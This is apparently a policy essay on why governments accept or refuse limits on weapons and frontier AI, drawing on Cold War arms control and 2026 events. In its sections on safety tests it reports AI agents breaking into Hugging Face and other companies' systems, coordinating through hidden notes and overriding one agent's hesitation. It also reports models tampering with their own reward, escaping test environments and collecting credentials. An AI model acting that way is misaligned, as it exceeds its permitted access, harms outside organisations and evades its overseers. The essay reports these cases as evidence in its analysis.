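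The treaty also suited the United States because it was ahead. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that August that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and prolong American technological superiority, because the United States had more experience of testing underground. The Soviet Union led in very large bombs and had exploded one of about 50 megatons in 1961, but McNamara did not think the United States needed a weapon of that size. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

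The treaty's terms cannot show which motive mattered more, since moving tests underground both dealt with the fallout and preserved the lead. The preceding years offer better evidence. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing late in 1958 without a treaty. When the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, Kennedy ordered underground tests within days and resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962, though he knew about the fallout by then. His fear of fallout did not keep him from testing while the Soviet Union did, but it made him want an agreement that would stop both countries.

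The United States wanted a ban on atmospheric tests years before the Soviet Union accepted one. Eisenhower offered it in 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered it again in September 1961. Khrushchev refused both times, then accepted in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and after his scientists had completed two large series of tests. A ban on all tests failed because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and Khrushchev would allow no more than three. The atmospheric ban avoided this dispute because both sides could detect explosions in the open air without inspectors.

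The United States stopped alone in only one of the six decisions, when it renounced biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would give up all methods of biological warfare and limit its research to defence. His warning that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including the risk of global epidemics, is the closest parallel to the fear of losing control of AI in the documents from these six decisions.

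But Nixon gave up very little. Trials in the Pacific during the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could infect people over large areas, but commanders had little use for them because they acted slowly and depended on the weather. As Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire, the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. A world without biological weapons favoured the United States because it had the strongest nuclear forces, and advisers such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson warned that an American programme would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

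Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons on the same day helps to separate these reasons, because he restricted the armed forces much less where they saw a use for a weapon. He promised never to use lethal chemicals first but kept the stockpile, and he exempted the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. The convention had no inspections. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 Soviet citizens. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat and continued the programme for more than a decade. This gives some reason to doubt that an AI accident would bring a government to the negotiating table.

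### Whether fear of one's own weapon was ever enough

| Decision | How far ahead officials thought they were | How decisive they thought the weapon | What they feared | What the limit would do to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (offered, but Moscow refused) | A monopoly, for four to 20 years | Very | Atomic war once others had the bomb | Keep it until the last stage, then end it |
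| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 (refused) | Possibly not at all | Disputed | A Soviet monopoly; for opponents, mass killing and fallout | Keep the lead in atomic bombs, but only if Moscow also held back |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 (accepted) | Ahead overall, behind in the largest bombs | Open-air tests useful, not essential | Fallout and the spread of nuclear weapons | Preserve it |
| Biological weapons, 1969 (accepted alone) | Hardly relevant, given their nuclear forces | Not very | Epidemics and cheap weapons for small states | Protect the nuclear lead |
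| MIRVs, 1972 (left out) | Several years | Important | Soviet defences and growing missile forces | Preserve it on American terms, erode it on Soviet terms |
| SDI, 1986 (refused) | Ahead in research, with nothing built | Potentially very | Soviet missiles and Soviet cheating | Hold it back in the laboratory |

Fear of the weapon itself did not decide any of these cases alone. It was strongest in Oppenheimer's committee, whose advice was rejected. In 1963, fear of fallout led governments to single out the tests that spread radioactivity and made the public want a treaty badly. Without the fallout there might have been no treaty that year. But Kennedy was willing to live with the danger until Khrushchev agreed to stop too, and McNamara could tell the Senate that the United States would stay ahead. Biological weapons come closest to an exception, since Nixon gave them up without waiting for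 any other country, but they were also the weapons his generals valued least.

Six decisions by one country are a small sample, and the governments that made them often had several reasons for the same choice. The pattern is still consistent with the earlier calculations. The United States accepted a limit when it expected to stay ahead afterwards or saw little value in the weapon. No American president accepted a limit on a weapon he thought might be decisive while a rival was free to build it. The Baruch Plan is the one offer to give up a weapon that officials considered decisive, and it would have let the United States keep the weapon until they were sure that nobody else could have it.

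### What the arms-control scholars add

Inspections came up in nearly every case. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states often reject deals that would benefit both sides, because monitoring close enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much about the inspected state's forces. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this argument to AI, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. Inspecting a frontier model closely enough to verify a limit might expose trade secrets and military weaknesses, whereas inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

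The contrast with nuclear weapons is less sharp than this suggests. Soviet atomic plants had little to do with the rest of the economy, but Stalin still refused inspections in 1946 because any inspector in a closed country could see too much. Nuclear inspections became easier later, when governments asked for less than Baruch had. A limit on AI might also avoid some of the difficulty if inspectors could check it by counting chips or measuring electricity use, without looking inside the models.

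Vaynman and Volpe's conditions for an agreement are more discouraging. States must be unable to keep an advantage secret for long, and they must gain little by cheating. For AGI, they write, this means that being first must not give any state a massive advantage in eliminating its adversaries. They assume that the great powers will reach the important milestones at about the same time, so the condition could well hold. A state convinced of AGI rejects that assumption by definition. Because it disagrees with Vaynman and Volpe about what AGI can do, it may refuse a deal they consider workable.

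They propose a cartel of leading states and companies rather than a restraint deal. The cartel would set standards for military AI, such as hidden markers or separate hardware, so that outsiders could tell it from civilian AI. They compare this to a change in rockets during the Cold War. Military missiles and space launchers started out alike in the 1960s, but by the 1970s the missiles stood in hardened underground silos and the launchers above ground. Planners had made these choices for other reasons, but the changes also made missiles easier to recognise.

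Fearon sees more room for agreement on keeping dangerous technology away from others. The United States and the Soviet Union discovered a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and he thinks the United States and China may find one in controlling chemical and biological weapons that AGI makes easier to build. This motive contributed to both the Partial Test Ban and the renunciation of biological weapons. Such agreements constrain a leader little because they mostly limit countries that are further behind, so they do not show that a leader would limit its own most capable systems. Fearon says he has no considered views on the danger that AI systems themselves might threaten security.

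### Where the comparison with AI fails

Bombs could go off by accident, and fallout and anthrax could harm the people who made them, but no bomb had aims of its own or could act against its owner. Opponents of the hydrogen bomb therefore had to argue that the world would be worse with the weapon in it, which was a weak argument against someone who expected the Russians to build it. A leader who believed that his own country's AI might escape control would have a stronger argument for limits. If Truman had thought there was a one-in-three chance that the American bomb would escape his control, the question of whether the Russians could build it too might not have settled the matter.

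The historical record may underestimate how far fear of its own weapon could push a state to accept limits, because no president ever felt that fear at full strength. The record is a better guide to whether a state would stop alone. In 1962, Kennedy could not prevent Soviet fallout by ending American tests, and a government that expected its rival to release an equally dangerous AI would face much the same choice.

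Private companies did not lead the work on any of these weapons either. The government paid for the hydrogen bomb and owned the laboratories, and Truman could start or stop the work by instructing a single agency. A limit on frontier AI would have to bind the companies that sell it, although Vaynman and Volpe point out that firms sometimes welcome international rules. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because they stood to lose up to $600 million a year if the United States did not join. But the convention let them keep selling their ordinary products, whereas a restraint deal would stop AI companies from developing their next products.

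## Why leading American developers ask for a coordinated slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, all said publicly that AI development should slow down. This is surprising, because a limit could stop their companies from developing their next products. Few people are more convinced of AGI than these leaders. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI also lead the field, so their support for a slowdown suggests that conviction and a lead are not enough to make a developer refuse restraint.

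### Break-ins during safety tests

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and run them on isolated machines whose only outside connection was a service for installing software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents began using this service in May to leave notes for one another, and then got it to make internet requests for them. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July without understanding what the notes meant, and the agents soon had a new place to leave them.

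The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents looked for answers elsewhere. They found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, combined them with previously unknown software flaws, and ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers. One agent reasoned that it should not harm an outside service and paused, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part. Most already had the answer they needed and kept going because they wrongly thought the grader would also check how they had found it.

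OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, the earliest from April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a testing partner's machines were online by mistake, so the models did not have to escape to reach real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was a real company. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise, and published a malicious software package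 that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A newer model realised that its target was real and stopped.

The models were misaligned, but humans had not permanently lost control of them, since OpenAI could shut its agents down once it knew what they were doing. Anthropic saw no evidence that any of its models had a goal of its own. The OpenAI case is more worrying because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said loss-of-control incidents were now possible.

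### Short halts, but no promise to stop

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's account of the pause, also says that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. On 7 August the company had announced a delay to its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had slowed one of its own models for this reason before.

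Anthropic paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had resumed most of that work by 31 August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner welcomed OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her argument that pacing means giving safety work enough time, however long the delay. But each company decided for itself when to resume, and neither adopted a formal pause on frontier development.

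Anthropic once promised to pause if it could not control a model. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company reasoned that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. It thought a company that kept them alone might fall behind, which would itself be bad for safety. Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards.

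These companies were therefore willing to pause development on their own for a few weeks to fix a problem, but not for as long as the danger lasted. A developer with a lead of several months can halt briefly and still be ahead afterwards.

An earlier halt at Anthropic gives some idea of what extra time can achieve. By spring 2026 the company was producing reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent, including broken tasks and tasks on which a model could cheat. As an experiment, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model without this training nor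 several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

Anthropic does not think faulty environments fully explain the incidents. Still, the experiment connects haste to misalignment in a way developers can address, and in this case a month was enough to find and fix a problem.

### What the developers offered, and their conditions

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down later and did not call for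 an immediate slowdown.

The letter had 1,224 signatures after a day, and Simon Willison later reported 1,324 on his weblog. Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki signed. Fortune (2026) also lists Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. In an early count, 546 signers worked at Anthropic, almost 10 percent of its staff, compared with about 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. Musk's company was absent.

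Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the letter's warning, that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", understated the danger. By his account, experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. The mild wording helped to attract signatures, but readers cannot tell from it how frightened the signers are.

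OpenAI's endorsement was cautious. It said there "may" be a point in the future when "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". It hoped to work with other developers on the necessary tools, with the US government leading the effort. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

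Anthropic went further on 31 August. It wanted AI companies to agree as soon as possible on a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together. It distinguished this from a company setting its own pace when safety and speed conflict.

"Lawful", "verifiable" and "effective" each set a condition. "Lawful" matters because competitors that agree to hold back their products may violate competition law, a problem OpenAI's Geoff Penington mentioned when he signed the letter. "Verifiable" means that a company that slows down can check that the others have too. As for "effective", Anthropic has said, as quoted by Lawfare, that a meaningful pause would have to include "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier".

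Amodei made his own appeal on 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," though he expected progress to seem fast even so. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that one of his reasons was that AI might improve itself faster than companies could learn to control it.

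Amodei also offered outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, regardless of what its competitors did (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). That access helps outsiders judge whether the company is being careful, but it does not limit what the company may build. Musk supported Amodei's appeal for a slowdown, and Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which took first place in Epoch AI's ranking.

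Later that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the danger depends on how carefully developers work. In the break-even calculation, he thinks developers can lower r. This is a reason to slow down, but it can also persuade a company that considers itself careful to stay in front.

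Anthropic's conditions may be hard to satisfy together. Inspectors can count chips from outside, but better algorithms let a company improve its models on the same chips, so limiting chips may not be effective. A limit on pretraining loss would not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has pointed out.

A limit based on what models can do would be more effective, but inspectors would need access to the models, which is what governments and companies least want to give a rival.

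### Slowing China as well

In May 2026 Anthropic published *2028*, an article that argued for a larger American lead over China, tighter chip controls, and action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Amodei repeated the last demand that summer, asking for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", and warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States. In his September essay he again asked Washington to keep its chip restrictions.

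Anthropic was also helping the American government compete directly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive hacking, presumably against China and Iran.

A leader that fears catastrophe would want both a slowdown and to hold China back. In the earlier example, a state that was 80 percent sure of winning preferred a deal that used up its lead only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 29 percent. For a deal that preserved its lead, the threshold was 6 percent. Amodei has put the risk at 10 percent or more. At 10 percent, the state would want the deal that preserved its lead but refuse the one that used it up. It would also want the deal enforced, since it would keep its word voluntarily only if the risk were above 20 percent. The example's numbers are invented, so they cannot prove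 that Amodei reasons this way, but they show that someone could sincerely make all of his demands at once.

As the follower, China would have the least reason to accept this kind of deal, since it would give up some of its chance to catch up and get only safety in return.

### How strong the grounds for fear are

The July incidents are weaker evidence of danger than they first appear, because the companies had switched off safeguards that normally protect the public. OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Someone who trusted the engineers could conclude that the companies needed to improve security rather than slow frontier development.

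On 30 July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later it also blamed two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

OpenAI's later findings about the training are a better reason for pacing than the break-in itself. During a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, probed system settings and sent one another unauthorised messages. Training then reinforced the probing, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the hacking test. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research also investigated the models' behaviour independently.

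If training for higher scores also teaches models to cheat, better security may not be enough, because each new model could be more capable and more inclined to look for a way out. Anthropic's incidents offer some evidence against this, since the newest of the three models was the only one that stopped on its own. But the company warned against reading much into three cases that were not a controlled comparison. A developer has good reason to be careful with the next generation of models, but this evidence doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, so a government could accept all of it and still put the risk below its threshold for acting.

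### Fear, rivalry or business

Critics suspected other motives. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists complaints that the companies wanted to shape regulation in their favour, were signalling virtue, were naive about China, and were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei asked for the race to slow down. The company was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that it was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. Such a company would benefit if all developers slowed down together and kept their places.

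Commercial interest explains Anthropic's position better than OpenAI's. Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI at its own game, and a company in second place has little reason to want a slowdown that keeps it there. Both might still gain if a slowdown protected them from cheaper competitors, including Chinese ones. However, OpenAI says that its pause brought significant costs and delays, and both companies published embarrassing details about their own models. A company seeking only good publicity would probably have avoided both the pause and the disclosures. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion, and customers would want to hear that OpenAI had dealt with it. The pause also lasted only two weeks, which is a small loss for a company that expects to build AGI.

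The developers' behaviour fits best with real fear and an unwillingness to stop unless others do. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because competitors had not made the same promise. Employees complained in their letter of pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and one signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. Lawfare explains that no company could be confident the others would follow, and that each might continue because it considered itself the most careful. In 2026 some of those asking for a halt were people who would have to order it, but they had the same reasons not to go first.

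Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but it could instead be a coordination game, in which Anthropic would slow down if it could see that OpenAI and Google had. The companies' statements fit either game, because a company that planned to cheat would also ask for a coordinated slowdown. A company accepting a limit that let its rivals catch up would be better evidence, but none has offered to.

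### Why companies cannot commit a state

Even if every leading American developer sincerely wanted to slow down, they could not give China what it would want in a restraint deal. Their managers could change course, investors could replace the managers, and a new company could hire their researchers. A voluntary halt would not stop the government from paying someone else to continue. Anthropic and OpenAI also cannot offer Beijing relief from export controls or send inspectors to Chinese data centres.

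The American government can overrule the companies. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. The department could also use its powers to enforce a limit, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

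OpenAI's staff also saw the danger more directly than government officials did, because they read the messages in which their own agents planned a break-in, while officials read a report about it. The stakes of losing the race differ too. A company would lose customers, but a government fears losing a war, so it could refuse a slowdown that the company wanted even if both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent.

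The developers show that people who are convinced of AGI and ahead in developing it can still want limits once they fear their own systems. They have not shown that they would accept limits that made them lose their lead, since nobody has offered them such a deal. They also could not sign one on behalf of the United States.

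## Why the United States government has refused limits

In September 2026 President Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, rejected the slowdown the developers had asked for. Trump said the United States was winning, and Bessent said China would not stop. A deal in which China agreed to limits could answer Bessent's objection, but probably not Trump's.

### The prize, the lead and the rival

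When reporters asked Trump about an AI slowdown on 13 September, he answered that the United States led China and that "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

A deal could give Trump part of what he wants, because the United States would stay ahead if both countries slowed down equally. A permanent ceiling might not let him win, depending on what he means by winning, which he did not say. If he means what David Sacks meant, a world that runs on American technology, the United States could win with models no more capable than today's. If he means being first to AGI, he would have to refuse a permanent ceiling, because it would keep anyone from reaching AGI.

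Trump also denied that the danger was real. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and said that robots would not take over the world. A confident leading state that sees no risk of catastrophe refuses even a deal that preserves its lead.

Trump was slightly less absolute in Ireland. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, quotes him as saying "we can put guardrails" and then complaining that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. He also said that winning would help deal with the risks. On that view, a slowdown makes AI more dangerous because it makes a Chinese victory more likely.

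Bessent had rejected a pause on 8 September because "the Chinese won't pause", but he did not call the danger imaginary. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked him about executives who feared losing control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." Trump's belief that the risk is zero is enough to rule out a deal, and so is Bessent's belief that there is no chance China would comply.

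If Beijing accepted a limit and inspectors could confirm its compliance, that would resolve Bessent's objection but not Trump's. Trump would still believe that the United States was giving up a victory to avoid a nonexistent danger, and he might take Beijing's willingness to stop as proof that China was losing.

Like Trump, though, Bessent wants the United States to keep its lead. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he told Congress that Anthropic's Mythos model was a step towards AGI (Revell 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). An official who believes both claims has a reason to race even if he trusts his rival.

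### Whether distrust is the real obstacle

Bessent's words fit both a coordination game, in which the United States would prefer to pause if China did, and a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would prefer to race whatever China did. A government set on racing would also say that China won't pause, because this sounds better than saying that it wants to win. His government's conduct would be better evidence of which game applies.

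A government that refused limits only because it distrusted its rival would offer to accept them if the rival did too. Kennedy kept offering Khrushchev a test ban, whereas Truman never asked Moscow for a joint pledge on the hydrogen bomb. The Trump administration has so far behaved more like Truman's. None of the announcements from its summits with China includes an American offer to pause frontier development if China did.

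A government whose only objection to limits was that China would cheat would pay for ways to check on China. It should want the pacing tools that the developers' employees asked for in July, and should be willing to let Chinese inspectors use them in American data centres.

The US government's reaction to a Chinese refusal would also help show whether it wants limits. On 24 September, hours before he met Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Xi sounded more cooperative later that day. If Trump described China's position correctly, a president who wanted restraint and was held back only by distrust would have been disappointed, but Trump presented it as a point of agreement between the two countries.

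Bessent's statements are hard to reconcile. A week after saying that a pause was impossible, he told a House committee that AI companies could "stop any time they want to", according to KTRH's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026). If all the leading American companies stopped, the United States would pause while China carried on. He may have meant only that one worried company could stop while the others continued. He may also have been thinking about blame, since he has said that the government will not serve as a "liability shield" for AI companies, as Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*.

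It is also unclear how far Bessent speaks for the president. On 25 September Trump announced that Bessent would not become his AI czar. Trump planned to appoint a separate adviser and create an "AI force", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). Even if Chinese negotiators satisfied Bessent, they could not be sure that Trump would agree.

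### What the summits produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and talked about AI each time. None of the resulting agreements limits frontier development, including how large a model either country can train or how fast.

At the Beijing summit in May, the American and Chinese delegations discussed a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Such a protocol would restrict outsiders' access to the technology without requiring either government to give up anything. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent thought Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead.

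Bessent then met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI between the two countries. The agenda included loss of control over AI agents, as well as cyber and biological attacks.

The White House published the results of the Washington summit late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about serious incidents. The announcement did not make clear which incidents would count or what a government would have to disclose. A week later, Bessent still described the notification process as something he planned to propose.

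The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the two sides should have no illusions about their differences.

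Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The pledge limits how armed forces use AI, but each country can still build a system that would give it a decisive advantage, provided a person gives the order to use it. Bessent said the pledge had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

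Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that by July American planners were already treating the summit as a backdrop for the two leaders. Reuters expects them to take up unfinished business on tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce, and a limit on AI training would be a surprise.

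The talks could still make a later restraint deal easier. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a system and Beijing reported it through the channel, Washington would learn that China's leaders had something to fear from their own AI and that they could be honest about it, unlike the Soviet government after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. But no rule that the two sides have published requires a government to disclose an accident.

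Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe. But both have also proclaimed how valuable AI is for global competition, which she said makes it hard for them to take aggressive action together.

Bessent has given two explanations for Beijing's willingness to talk. In May he credited the American lead. In October he said that Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their own open models were, and that an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had helped to change their minds. If the October explanation is correct, Beijing is talking partly because it fears its own technology, and the United States doesn't need a large lead to keep it talking.

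### The limits Washington imposed at home

The administration was restricting American companies even as it refused to limit AI jointly with China. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that let developers decide whether the government would review their new models. Officials could get access to a participating developer's top model up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

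That same month the government showed that it could also compel a company. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Users got them back on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Bessent described it similarly in October, saying that reviews are voluntary but that the administration reserves the right to step in if a company pushes ahead despite safety concerns.

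Fear of misuse seems to have motivated the Anthropic order. Garekar reports that officials worried users could get around the models' cybersecurity guardrails. The order's focus on foreign nationals also suggests that misuse was the concern, because someone who expects a model to escape human control has no reason to care about its users' nationality.

The use of export controls is weaker evidence, because the United States has no safety law written for AI and officials had to use export controls whatever they feared. They also acted before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Since then, Bessent has discussed uncontrolled agents with China and told worried companies to slow down, which suggests he takes loss of control more seriously than the June order indicated.

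Still, a limit on release does little to prevent loss of control. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during an internal test, and a promise never to sell the model would not have stopped them. A government that feared this kind of failure would also want rules for training and testing.

Fear of misuse and fear of losing control also lead to different kinds of agreement. A government that fears misuse wants to keep powerful AI away from hackers, terrorists and foreign armies, and the May protocol and the chip restrictions both fit this aim. It can pursue that aim while building more powerful AI for itself. Only a government that fears losing control of its own systems has a safety reason to stop building them.

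The June order cost Anthropic 19 days of sales but let the company go on training its next models, so the American lead was safe. The administration evidently doesn't think that every restriction on an American developer will let China win. It has accepted the kind of limit that the leading country should find easiest to accept.

### What could change the government's position

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said development was too fast, and 8 percent said it was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

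These polls do not show that Americans want a deal with China. People who think AI is moving too fast may change their minds when a president tells them that slowing down means losing to Beijing. Trump, who can't stand for election again, has also resisted public opinion before. Superville and Tang report that he kept supporting data centres while politicians in both parties backed away from them.

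Public anger could slow American AI development without any deal with China. Voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in November, by CNBC's count, and opposed the data centres in nearly all of them. If enough towns refuse, American companies will have less computing power and China will have promised nothing in return. This could give a president who cares about America's lead a reason to seek concessions from China while he can still offer a slowdown in exchange.

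Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although AI did not seem to decide many races. Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto would take two thirds of both houses, including many Republicans.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model, which would give the practice of June 2026 a legal basis.

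The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to a limit on frontier development. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Under the act, an American president could promise China a slowdown and have the legal power to keep that promise, which the developers cannot do.

But the president would not have to use the bill's most important power, so one who thinks the danger is a hoax could sign the bill and never use it. Most of the measures would also take 18 months to start. If the bill became law in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028, four months before Trump leaves office. The act would therefore probably help his successor's negotiators more than his own.

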